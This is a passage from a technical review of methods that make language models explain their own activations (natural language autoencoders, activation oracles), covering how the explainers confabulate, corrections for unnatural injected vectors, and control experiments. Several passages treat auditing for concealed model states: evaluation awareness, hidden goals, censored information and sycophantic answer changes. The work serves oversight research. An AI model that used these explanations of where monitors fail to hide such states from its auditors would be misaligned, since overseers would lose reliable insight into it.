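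The table compares the two rewards on the same three models. "Behavior" measures how well the readout predicts whether the model will answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

| Model | Reward | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per readout | Questions about the text | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% | 72.9% |
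| Gemma-3-12B | standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% | 82.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% | 84.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% | 73.6% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% | 69.6% |

Flow-NLA reduced the share of bad claims by 8.5 to 17 percentage points with little change in how useful the readouts were. The verbalizers in each pair received activations from the same layer of the same model, so the improvement can't come from more natural input. The new reward may not explain all of it. Lek and colleagues warn that other differences between the runs limit conclusions about the cause. The Flow-NLA runs also scored readouts with a slowly updated average of the reconstructor instead of its latest version.

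The four-direction example doesn't explain why the claims improved, because it shows a true statement going unrewarded rather than a false one being rewarded. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA may still favor unsupported wording when it helps predict the activation. Between 61 and 73 percent of claims are still unsupported or contradicted, so most of the problem evidently remains.

### Training explainers to avoid false claims

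Bazzani and Mossing added accuracy to the reward. They took three NLAs for Qwen3-8B that had completed 500 rounds of reinforcement learning and trained them for 50 more. In these rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each readout with the source text and with four possible continuations, then gave it a score s from 1 to 9. The new reward was

reconstruction reward + β · (s − 5)/4

with β set so that the judge's score caused about half of the variation in the total. Correct and specific claims raised the score, false ones lowered it, and claims that the judge couldn't check had no effect.

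The readouts became substantially more accurate after 50 extra rounds. These rounds used the same kind of activation as the 500 before them, so greater familiarity is unlikely to explain such a quick improvement. The verbalizers could evidently have been more accurate all along, at least by leaving out claims they had little basis for.

But the readouts also became less likely to name a concept that Bazzani and Mossing had added to the activations by steering, possibly because a steered concept isn't in the source text. A verbalizer that learns to write only what the text supports might omit the concept, even though naming it would describe the activation accurately. This can't be the full explanation, because the secret words in the Taboo models aren't in the text either, and the ability to reveal them didn't meaningfully decline. Checking readouts against the text still carries some risk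 of missing such concepts, and auditors are often looking for something the text doesn't contain.

The timing of the penalty also mattered. When Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training, the readouts made fewer false claims mainly because the readouts had become vague. One source text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA penalized throughout training placed it in a "likely university setting", which is correct but much less informative. After only 50 rounds with the judge, the vagueness score rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6.

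Results from Zhao and colleagues also suggest that explainers need to learn what to leave out. They first trained an explainer to reconstruct text from activations, a task that treats every word as equally important. This explainer did worse than those trained on questions and answers. They then trained it further with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. After that, it outperformed the strongest of the other explainers.

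When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the explainer on only the preferred responses, it improved only marginally. Those responses should have provided much of the benefit if the explainer had mainly needed practice at turning vectors into good descriptions, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the contrast with bad descriptions. That contrast isn't always easy to provide. Bauer and colleagues tried preference optimization on activation oracles and got unstable results, partly because their judge model couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones.

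### Vague and confident answers from activation oracles

Activation oracles have an additional source of error because the question suggests what an answer should look like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles from Claude Opus 4.6 and found their fabrications harder to recognize than those of NLAs. In one test, the activation came from a request about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle had to explain the target model's answer. It made up a story about memorable brand names. Simple rewordings of a question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10 percent in either direction.

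*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the released oracles for the Qwen3 models. The activations came from the models and a depth the oracles had trained on, but the questions were new to them and the text was often a model's written reasoning. Many answers were too vague to be wrong. When the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently gave false ones. For a problem about arranging plates around a table, an oracle described arranging the letters in "BANANA", a different problem that involves similar mathematics.

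An oracle did little or no better than chance on the three tests that it couldn't pass by reconstructing the nearby text. In the first, it had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model had written any of it. It produced the same few numbers for every problem, often 10 and 12, whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369.

Another test used logic and math problems in two versions, one complete and one missing a crucial piece of information. The researchers picked short phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that the target model had written for both versions of a problem. The oracle received activations from identical words, so only the model's internal state could differ. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. For complete problems, it reported missing information 59 percent of the time.

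In the remaining test, the target model changed its answer to match a user's stated preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this reasoning from reasoning the user hadn't influenced.

Bauer and colleagues replied that near-chance results on yes-or-no questions can be misleading. Oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" to everything, which gives an accuracy of 50 percent when half of the correct answers are "Yes". Such an oracle may still give "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" is correct than when it isn't. To detect this, they used a ranking score, which measures how often a random case where the answer is "Yes" gets a higher score for "Yes", relative to "No", than a random case where the answer is "No". Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect oracle scores 1. On a test of whether a model was giving in to a user's preference,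 the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but a ranking score of 0.83.

So the oracle can get much of the relevant information from an activation and still give a false answer, because it is biased toward one word. This error can occur even if the activation doesn't disrupt the oracle's processing. The reply doesn't completely resolve the dispute over user influence, though. The critics' own ranking score was only 0.60, but they used a larger model, and with just ten cases of each kind, chance alone could have moved the score by 0.1 or more. The reply also doesn't cover the arithmetic test, which has no yes-or-no answer, although the correct number might have ranked high among the oracle's other options.

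### Answers from reconstructed text

Some of the oracles' correct answers are less impressive than they look because they come from text inversion, which means recovering the words near an activation. Context prediction, the largest part of the oracles' training, rewards them for doing this.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested whether an activation oracle could explain why models stop mid-reasoning, write "Wait" and change course. About 10 percent of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific, and about half of these remained after the researchers removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text alone.

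They then edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to stop, but left the words the activations came from unchanged. In one example, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The original reasoning used an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit. The oracle correctly switched to an answer about digits, but "units digit" appeared immediately before the words the activations came from. All of its correct updates repeated a nearby keyword in this way.

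An oracle like this answers reliably only when the nearby text contains the answer. When asked about the model's internal state, the oracle has to guess from the text, and its guess can be false even if it read the activation without difficulty. The training task would be at fault, because it rewarded recovering words and rarely required anything more.

Text inversion doesn't account for everything explainers can do. NLAs have named secret words that weren't in the prompt, which Torrielli and colleagues present as evidence against text inversion. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer facts such as an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age and an old book's period from either the text or NLA readouts of its activations. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate with the readouts than with the text. A verbalizer that only copied the text would be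 unlikely to produce this result.

Bauer and colleagues introduced training questions that often can't be answered just by recovering the preceding words, which makes text inversion less useful. With all the changes to the recipe, the oracles' specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is chance. The oracles also did substantially better on a test that uses the same words in different contexts and checks whether the answers differ.

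Bauer and colleagues attribute an initial increase in hallucinations to the oracles' more specific answers, which gave them more opportunities to be wrong. With the later changes, the oracles' score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8 to 84.6 percent. Hallucinations also decreased roughly in proportion to the number of activations the oracle received, which again suggests that a single activation often lacks some of the information. The improved oracles still hallucinate often, but asking the same question several times gives some indication of which answers to doubt.

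### Answers from the explainer's own knowledge

An oracle can also answer from what it learned before it received any activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* illustrates this with Chinese models that have learned about politically censored events but refuse to discuss them or give false answers. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the same model, so it has learned about the events too. When it reports that the target model is hiding information about the persecution of Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, it may have found this in the activations or recognized the topic from the question.

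The researchers compared the oracle's answers with and without an injected activation, and on some prompts the oracle revealed more censored information without it. Fine-tuning on questions about hidden instructions seems, by itself, to have weakened the model's censorship. An ordinary copy of the model that read the conversation as text did about as well as the oracle on most prompts, and sometimes better. The oracle's answers here were often true, but they would have sounded just as informed if the activation had contained nothing about the subject.

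## Methods for keeping injected states close to natural activations

Making injected activations more natural could help untrained explainers, and could help with vectors that no text produces, such as SAE features. It can't fix errors that come from an explainer's training or its prior. Most methods for doing this come from research on patching and steering, and few researchers have tried them on readouts.

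### Measuring how unnatural a vector is

The simplest measure is the distance from the injected vector to the nearest activation in a sample of natural ones. It assumes nothing about the shape of the natural distribution, but an ordinary activation can seem unusual if the sample contains nothing like it.

Mahalanobis distance compares the vector with the whole cloud of natural activations. It divides each deviation by how much natural activations vary in that direction:

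D(h)² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the natural activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which measures how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

An example with two coordinates shows what norm matching can miss. Suppose the natural activations at the injection site form a bell-shaped cloud around (10, 0). The coordinates are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so

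D(h)² = ((h₁ − 10)/2)² + (h₂/0.5)²

| Vector | Length | Mahalanobis distance | Natural activations at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | all |
| (14, 0) | 14 | 2 | 13.5% |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 16.1 | practically none |

A test of length would flag (14, 0), which is fairly ordinary, and pass (6, 8), which is far from the cloud. Norm matching to a length of 10 leaves (6, 8) unchanged. Even the best length, about 0.57, gives a distance of 4.9, and only about 6 in a million natural activations are that far out.

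When activations have thousands of coordinates, a large Mahalanobis distance may reflect differences that later layers ignore. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026), a study of image encoders, shows that dividing by the variance gives every direction equal weight. In one encoder, 95 of 768 directions account for about two-thirds of a vector's squared length but only 12 percent of its squared Mahalanobis distance. The rest of the squared distance comes from directions in which natural vectors barely vary.

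The measure also works best when natural activations form an elliptical cloud, because vectors at the same distance are then equally probable. *Genesis Steering* (2026) assumes this shape in a proof. If natural activations form a ring instead, the center has a distance of 0 even though it is empty.

*TrustMix* (2026) reports that using features from intermediate layers and averaging the distances detects unfamiliar inputs better than using the last layer alone. This suggests that, for an injection, it may help to check the placeholder's activations at several later layers as well as at the injection site.

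Earth Mover's Distance compares two sets of vectors, so it can show that a method tends to produce unnatural vectors, but not whether one readout is trustworthy. A generative model of natural activations can score a single vector by estimating how probable it is. The simplest version, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve on every natural activation and adds the curves up.

Grant and colleagues used all of these except Mahalanobis distance to compare patched activations with natural ones. These measures show how much the activations differ, but not whether the difference matters. In Liu and Chen's experiments with planted pathways, distance poorly predicted which patches had used one of those pathways.

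### Projecting onto natural activations

A researcher can also replace an unnatural vector with a nearby natural one. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which natural activations vary most. In the local version that Grant and colleagues describe, the researcher finds the natural activations nearest to the vector x, computes their mean μ, and puts their r main directions into the columns of a matrix Q. The corrected vector is

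Π(x) = μ + QQᵀ(x − μ)

The formula keeps the part of the deviation that lies along the main directions and deletes the rest. In the two-coordinate example, applying it to the whole cloud with one main direction turns (6, 8) into (6, 0), which has a Mahalanobis distance of 2. But the formula doesn't limit how far a vector lies from the mean along a main direction. It would leave (40, 0) unchanged, although that is 15 standard deviations from the mean.

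Projection onto a convex hull limits where an injected vector can end up. The researcher moves the vector to the nearest point in the hull, which contains every weighted average of the sampled natural activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. But when activations have thousands of coordinates, a hull built from a limited sample excludes most new natural activations, because a new activation nearly always lies beyond the whole sample in some direction.

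The hull can also include regions that natural activations never occupy. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The activations for the seven possible answers formed a loop. They used PCA to reduce the activations to 64 dimensions, averaged them for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the model's activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

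Along the curve, the model's answer shifted gradually through the days in between. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors, and in some tasks, near the middle of the line, unrelated words became more probable than any single correct option. Yet every point on the straight line is a weighted average of natural activations, so it already lies inside their convex hull, and projecting it onto the hull would not have changed it.

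Straight-line distance was also a poor measure of how much the output changed. In a similar task about people's ages, its correlation with the change in output was 0.36, compared with 0.999 for distance along the curve.

Other papers avoid building the curved surface by hand. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses a nonlinear form of PCA, so it has to approximate the conversion back into an activation. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the surface with an autoencoder.

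These methods were designed for steering, and their success there doesn't easily carry over to explaining activations. Wurgaft and colleagues had to know that the activations were about days of the week before they could fit a curve through them, but someone using an explainer is trying to find out what the activations are about. Grant and colleagues tested projection only in their small hand-built network, and after the correction the network no longer assigned the vector to the intended class.

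### The Counterfactual Latent loss

Instead of correcting a vector afterward, Grant and colleagues train the patch to produce natural vectors. Suppose a patch is meant to set one variable to u while another keeps the value w. The researcher collects natural activations from inputs where the variables really have those values and averages them. The average, h_CL, becomes the target for the patched activation ĥ:

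L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ · (ĥ · h_CL) / (‖ĥ‖ ‖h_CL‖)

The first term penalizes distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. When Grant and colleagues trained distributed alignment search (DAS) on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, they added this loss to the usual one with a weight ε:

total loss = ε · L_CL + L_DAS

With a small ε, Earth Mover's Distance fell and the patches still changed the model's answers as intended.

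Another version applies the Counterfactual Latent loss only to the part of the activation that carries the variables. The test used artificial activations of 18 numbers, two that determined the class and 16 that were noise, and a small network that sorted the activations into ten classes. DAS trained only to produce the right answers had a divergence of 0.032 along the two meaningful coordinates, compared with 0.007 when trained only on the Counterfactual Latent loss. Accuracy was almost the same, at 99.7 and 99.9 percent.

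Grant and colleagues warn that smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out. They also acknowledge that the synthetic settings are simple and that the loss doesn't specifically target harmful divergence.

They tested the loss on patching, not readouts. The loss would be hard to apply to an activation of unknown meaning, because computing h_CL requires knowing what the activation should represent. It could serve as an extra term when training a correction on labeled vectors, such as the adapters of Pepper and colleagues, which were trained using only the probability of the label.

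### Generative models that pull a vector back

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on a billion activations from web text. The activations came from the middle layer of two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

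To correct an edited activation, they first rescale each coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1 across natural activations. They then mix the rescaled activation h with random noise ε:

z = (1 − t)h + tε

Luo and colleagues use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps, then undo the rescaling. Because the model has learned only from natural activations, the result tends to be more natural than the original injected activation. The setting t controls how much the activation can change, and they used 0.5 for steering.

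The diffusion models were checked with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of activations. For the smaller Llama, activations generated from pure noise had a distance of 0.53 from real ones, compared with 1.99 for SAE reconstructions and 0.22 between two samples of real activations. The result was weaker for the larger Llama, where the distances were 5.93 for generated activations, 6.91 for SAE reconstructions and 2.60 between two real samples.

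In the main steering test, Luo and colleagues took 500 SAE features and added each one to the larger Llama's activations. With the correction, the text matched the feature's description better at the same level of fluency. For a feature about scientific testing, plain steering made the model keep repeating "the determination of the method for", while the corrected version produced a normal sentence about testing methods. In a separate test that steered the smaller model toward positive sentiment, the correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation.

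This is good evidence that off-distribution activations can damage a model's output, and that making them more natural can repair some of the damage. But much of the damage was loss of fluency, and confabulated readouts are already fluent. Luo and colleagues tested steering and simple classification, but didn't give corrected activations to an explainer. They also suggest the diffusion model's error could flag unusual activations, but leave this for future work.

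In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model that also takes a written description, such as "Be helpful". To steer, they move an activation partway back toward noise under a description of its current state, then regenerate it under a description of the desired state. A single model could steer personality, truthfulness and other properties. Using this method for self-interpretation would be risky, because regenerating an unknown activation under a description would add the description's content to the activation.

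Shi and colleagues use the same model to read an activation without an explainer. They reconstruct the activation under each of several candidate labels and choose the label with the smallest error. They tested this method on distinguishing toxic from harmless text. It avoids invented details, but the correct label has to be among the candidates. Flow-NLA, from Lek and colleagues, also denoises activations, but uses the result to reward the verbalizer's text rather than to correct the verbalizer's input.

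### A correction can erase what an investigator wants to read

The main objection to all these methods is that what makes an activation unusual may be what the investigator is looking for. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the 8 in (6, 8) represents a hidden goal. Projection gives (6, 0), which is natural but no longer contains the goal. An explainer could describe (6, 0) accurately and still give a false account of the original activation.

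For diffusion models, we can estimate the loss in a simple case. Suppose natural activations form a bell-shaped cloud and the diffusion model has learned it perfectly. Consider a deviation from the mean along one of the cloud's main axes, where natural activations have variance λ after the rescaling. On average, the correction shrinks this deviation to the following fraction of its size:

√( λ / (λ + t²/(1 − t)²) )

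| Variance λ in that direction | Fraction kept at t = 0.1 | Fraction kept at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 10% |

The correction therefore removes the most from the directions in which ordinary activations vary least. Those directions may contain artifacts of the injection, but they may also contain concepts that rarely come up in web text, such as a model's suspicion that someone is testing it. Lowering t preserves more of both. Real activations don't form such a simple cloud, so the percentages are only illustrative.

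The correction removes some useful information even from natural activations. When Luo and colleagues applied it at t = 0.5 to ordinary activations of the larger Llama, the language model's prediction loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for SAE reconstructions. They suggest that a diffusion model that also receives the original activation might lose less information.

For a trained explainer, the correction may not be worth this drawback. The NLAs that Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested could read combinations such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" without correction, and pulling such a vector toward the nearest ordinary activation might turn it into just "king".

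### Natural for which layer?

A vector that is typical of the layer it came from can be atypical of the layer that receives it. Suppose natural activations are centered on (6, 8) at layer 19 and on (10, 0) at layer 2, and the vector (6, 8) is taken from layer 19 and injected at layer 2. A correction based on layer 19 would change almost nothing, because the vector is already typical there, while a correction based on layer 2 would treat most of the vector as an error.

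In this case, the explainer needs each layer-19 activation translated into a layer-2 activation with the same meaning. Projection and denoising don't do this. They are better suited to SAE features, activation differences and steered activations, which are unnatural even for their own layer. Luo and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on all 16 layers of the smaller Llama. It can generate activations for any of them, but it has not learned which activations correspond across layers.

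Natural activations at the injection site may not be the right target for a trained explainer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trained explainers on single SAE features and used complete activations as the out-of-distribution test. Making an SAE feature more like a complete activation could therefore move it further from such an explainer's training data. Matching the training data doesn't guarantee the best readout either, since the NLA of Bazzani and Mossing sometimes gave better readouts for earlier layers than for the one it was trained on.

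*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes adapters that translate activations from several language models into layer-20 activations of Qwen2.5-7B, the distribution on which the explainer was trained. The researchers gave the translated activations to the existing NLA for that layer. They also trained a classifier to recognize behavioral information in the NLA's readouts of Qwen's own activations. The classifier was 95.3 percent accurate on those readouts, 88.2 to 94.4 percent on readouts of translated activations from the main group of other models, and 84.9 percent on those from another model, OLMo.

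An unchanged explainer can thus give useful readouts of another model's activations if the translation is good enough. But a classifier can succeed even when many details in a readout are false, so these figures don't measure how much the NLA confabulated.

### Vectors that are natural only one at a time

None of these corrections accounts for context. Luo and colleagues, for instance, model each token's activation separately, so their method can't detect when a vector that is natural on its own doesn't fit the words around it.

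An experiment with images suggests that keeping injected states close to natural activations matters. In *Concepts Are Distributions*, Bhattacharjee (2026) used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that represents a picture as 576 vectors, one per patch, and describes it in words. Bhattacharjee replaced the vectors covering one object with vectors for a different object, such as a giraffe, without changing the model or the picture, and checked whether the caption named the new object. Each new vector had the same length as the one it replaced and came from the same stage of the model.

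| Vectors put in place of the object | Captions that named the new object |
|---|---|
| average of a real object's vectors, repeated | 6.7% |
| a real object's vectors, with each coordinate shuffled separately | 20.0% |
| random vectors based on a real object's mean and covariance | 52.7% |
| a real object's vectors | 50.0% |

Repeating one arbitrary real vector in every patch worked in only 1.9 percent of cases, and repeating the most representative one worked in 22.6 percent. Each copy was a natural activation of the right length at the right stage, but no real object produces the same vector across all patches. The random vectors worked as well as those from a real object because they varied together in a natural way, even though none of them was a real activation.

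Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether more natural input improves what an unmodified model writes about injected vectors. The result supports the off-distribution hypothesis, although the varied vectors may also carry more information about the object than the repeated average. The result may be relevant to SelfIE, which puts the same activation into five neighboring placeholders. However, an object in a picture can cover more than a hundred patches, while an activation taken from a single token has no natural set of neighbors to copy.

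## How to check whether a readout depends on the activation

The simplest check is to change the activation, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the readout changes. The readout's accuracy isn't enough to tell whether the explainer used the activation. A true readout may come from the question, general knowledge, or a guess, and a false one may mean that the explainer misread the activation or barely used it.

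### Swapping in another vector

One possible replacement is a random vector of the same length. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) used this control in a related setting, where researchers translated activations from one model and injected them into another. With random vectors, accuracy fell to zero, so matching the length wasn't enough. Shuffling the translated activations among the examples also greatly reduced accuracy, so not just any translated activation would work. In 13 of the 396 examples, the shuffle had returned the example's own activation, so the researchers repeated the test on the other 383.

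Replacing the injected activation with one from another text is a better test of an explainer than replacing it with noise. A random vector is probably less natural than a real activation, and the explainer might fail for that reason alone. A real activation from the same layer, injected in the same way, is about as unfamiliar as the original. If the readout stays the same after the swap, the explainer isn't using whatever distinguishes the two activations.

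Swapping also gives reconstruction scores a meaningful zero. A reconstruction can resemble the wrong activation to some degree, so Dingeto measures the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and mismatched activations, calls it the floor, and rescales:

adjusted score = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84, where 0 is the mismatched level and 1 is perfect. Its readouts as a whole clearly contain information about the activation, even if some of their individual claims are unreliable.

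The information in a readout may come only from the nearby text. Researchers can rule this out by keeping the words the same while the model's internal state differs. Bauer and colleagues do this by taking activations from identical words in different contexts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) varies the target model instead. The researchers ask models with different secret words for a hint, but write the same neutral reply for all of them. They then run each model once on the finished conversation, so a difference between readouts can't come from the text.

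Swapping between models also reveals false alarms. In the Taboo tests by Blasi Núñez and colleagues, the default answer "book" appeared in 40 percent of the Qwen2.5-7B readouts for models with a different word. Finding "book" in the readouts of the "book" model is therefore weak evidence that the NLA read it from the activation.

An oracle's answer to a question with two options can depend on their order. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the target model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then asks again with the options reversed. Averaging the two results cancels a preference for whichever option comes last.

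A researcher can test an open-ended claim, which has no fixed alternatives, by looking for it where it should be absent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any readout suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations, and treated this 4 percent as an approximate noise floor. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried. These comparisons can't rule out text inversion, because the text differs in all of them.

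### Taking the activation away

Another control removes the activation and gives the model only the source text and the question. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* to factual questions that earlier studies had used to show that explainers work. The questions cover six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The table gives average accuracy.

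| Model | Explainer trained on LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text and question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Patchscopes did worst, even though it injected the activation at every layer in turn and was counted as correct if any of the resulting outputs contained the answer.

The trained explainer received no source text, so it must have used the activations to identify the country in each question. But the country's name would have been enough, because the explainer could supply the currency from its own training. Li and colleagues tested this by training a separate model to rebuild the source text from all of its layer-15 activations. An ordinary Llama given the rebuilt text also answered about 64 percent of the questions correctly. A good score on these questions therefore shows that the activations preserve the input, but not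 that the explainer can report anything the target model added.

To test for knowledge that only the target model has, Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on biographies of invented people with invented attributes. Neither Patchscopes nor the LatentQA explainer recovered a single attribute. After they taught the explainer the same kind of facts, it averaged 24 percent across six attributes. They then gave this explainer activations from a target model that had never learned the facts. A faithful readout should have contained none of them, but the explainer averaged 27 percent.

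Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers may be lucky guesses. But the score was no higher when the target model knew the facts, which suggests the explainer was answering from its own knowledge. Activation oracles have recovered some facts about fictional people from fine-tuned models, so this failure isn't universal.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* seems to support the opposite conclusion, because its explainers did best on their own model. In one task, the explainer receives a sentence, an activation from a second sentence, and the place where a researcher will patch it in. The explainer must predict the target model's answer after the patch. Each result below is the share of predictions that were exactly right.

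| Target model | Explained by itself | By itself, without the activation | By the other model, with the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 59.9% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 45.2% | 41.7% |

Removing the activation lowers the score by only three to four points, and a model that explains itself without the activation still scores higher than the other model does with it. So most of the advantage can't come from reading the injected vector. An explainer that starts as a copy of the target may just be good at predicting how the target will respond to a sentence. The patch also leaves the answer unchanged in about half of the cases, and the explainer may get many of those right from the sentence alone.

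The study's input ablation task leads to the same conclusion without injecting any activation. The target model answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicts what the answer would be without the hint. Qwen correctly predicted 83.4 percent of its own answers, while Llama correctly predicted 58.1 percent of Qwen's.

The study's third task is better evidence that explainers read vectors, because the explainer has to describe an SAE feature without any source text. As a control, the researchers looked up the most similar feature in the training data and returned its label, as an explainer that had only memorized that data might do. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own new features, and the lookup scored 58.5. On complete activations, which weren't in the training data, Llama scored 49.7, the lookup 38.9, and an explainer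 based on Qwen 21.1.

Here too, the explainer did not have to be the model that produced the activations. Llama-3-8B, whose activations are very similar to Llama-3.1-8B's, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 12.6 on complete activations when the map between the two models started out random, but 33.8 when the map was first fitted to align their activations. This supports the off-distribution hypothesis, because the explainer did better when the vectors were more like its own.

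Bauer and colleagues tried a stricter text-only control for activation oracles. They trained a copy of the model on the same questions but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. The copy performed about as well as the oracle. However, they ran the comparison only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence.

### Matched readouts and hard negatives

A swap between unrelated texts is easy to detect from the topic alone. Lek and colleagues avoid this with their pairs of similar texts, such as the two about Alice, Bob and the book. The readout of the other text in the pair serves as a hard negative, and the score compares the judge's answers to "Who lent the book?" with each readout:

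separation = log [ p(correct answer | matched readout) / p(correct answer | hard negative) ]

Suppose the correct answer is Alice. The judge gives "Alice" a probability of 0.8 with the matched readout, 0.5 with no readout, and 0.2 with the readout of the other text. The separation is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A readout that mentions only that someone lent a book would leave the judge at 0.5 in both cases, and the separation would be 0.

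The separation has two parts:

gain from the matched readout = log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47

penalty from the hard negative = log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92

In the experiments, the penalty was also the larger part. By late in training, it had grown to between 0.91 and 1.86, while the gain had reached only 0.31 to 0.49. This difference follows from the scoring and doesn't by itself show that readouts mislead more than they inform. Each readout in a pair serves as the matched readout for one text and as the hard negative for the other. If it raises the judge's probability for one answer from 0.5 to 0.8, it lowers the probability for the other from 0.5 to 0.2, and the fall is larger than the rise on a logarithmic scale.

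A high separation means the readout conveys more than the topic. It could still result from text inversion, because an explainer that recovered the sentence about Alice word for word would score very well.

### Agreement between samples and between tokens

The controls so far evaluate an explainer over many examples, but an auditor usually wants to know whether to believe one claim. Bauer and colleagues recommend asking an oracle the same question several times and accepting the answer only if most of the samples agree. On the secret-word task, a single answer was correct 46.6 percent of the time. When they drew ten samples per item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed, 94.3 percent of the remaining answers were correct. However, only 19.4 percent of items passed this filter, so it kept correct answers for only about 18 percent of all items.

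Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether readouts from neighboring tokens agreed. They ran an NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final readout also appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

Recurrence helped researchers investigate an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, Russian appeared in the readouts well before the model began to answer in it. Across five such transcripts, each with a different language, mentions of unrelated foreign languages stayed near zero. This pattern made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language.

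A basic weakness of checking agreement is that the samples all come from the same explainer. Suppose an explainer answers "book" 90 percent of the time, whatever the activation. At least eight of ten samples will then agree on "book" about 93 percent of the time, so the answer will usually pass the filter even though it contains no information about the activation. Activation oracles have shown similar defaults, such as producing the same few numbers for every arithmetic problem.

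Readouts from neighboring tokens aren't independent evidence. If an explainer recognizes Korean history at ten positions and associates it with one famous chronicle, it may name the chronicle at all ten. A second explainer would help only if it didn't share the first one's training data. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that false warm-start summaries continue to affect the claims of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) throughout training, so two NLAs that start from the same summaries could make the same mistake.

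Bauer and colleagues' filter would be more informative if combined with a swap, which replaces the original activation with activations from other models. If eight of ten samples name "moon" with the original activation and none do after the swap, a fixed default can't explain the agreement. If eight of ten name "book" in both cases, the agreement doesn't show that the readout depends on the activation.

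### Deleting or changing a claim

With an NLA, one can also use the reconstructor to check whether a claim helps rebuild the activation. Deleting a true claim worsens the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but results for individual transcripts are so noisy that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

Dingeto's method replaces a claim in the readout with a false alternative, keeping the readout's length and structure nearly the same. The edit has to be minimal because changing anything beyond the claim can make the reconstruction seem several times more dependent on that claim. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, the method recovered the topic only 28 percent of the time, so the finding that the reconstruction depends on about 2 percent of specific claims is a lower bound.

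A claim can also matter to the reconstruction because it belongs to a private code. Dingeto tests for this by scoring the readout with an independent reconstructor never trained on that verbalizer's output. In the synthetic experiments, the share of coded claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims continued to matter, so a worse reconstructor doesn't fully explain the drop.

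### Editing a readout and steering with the result

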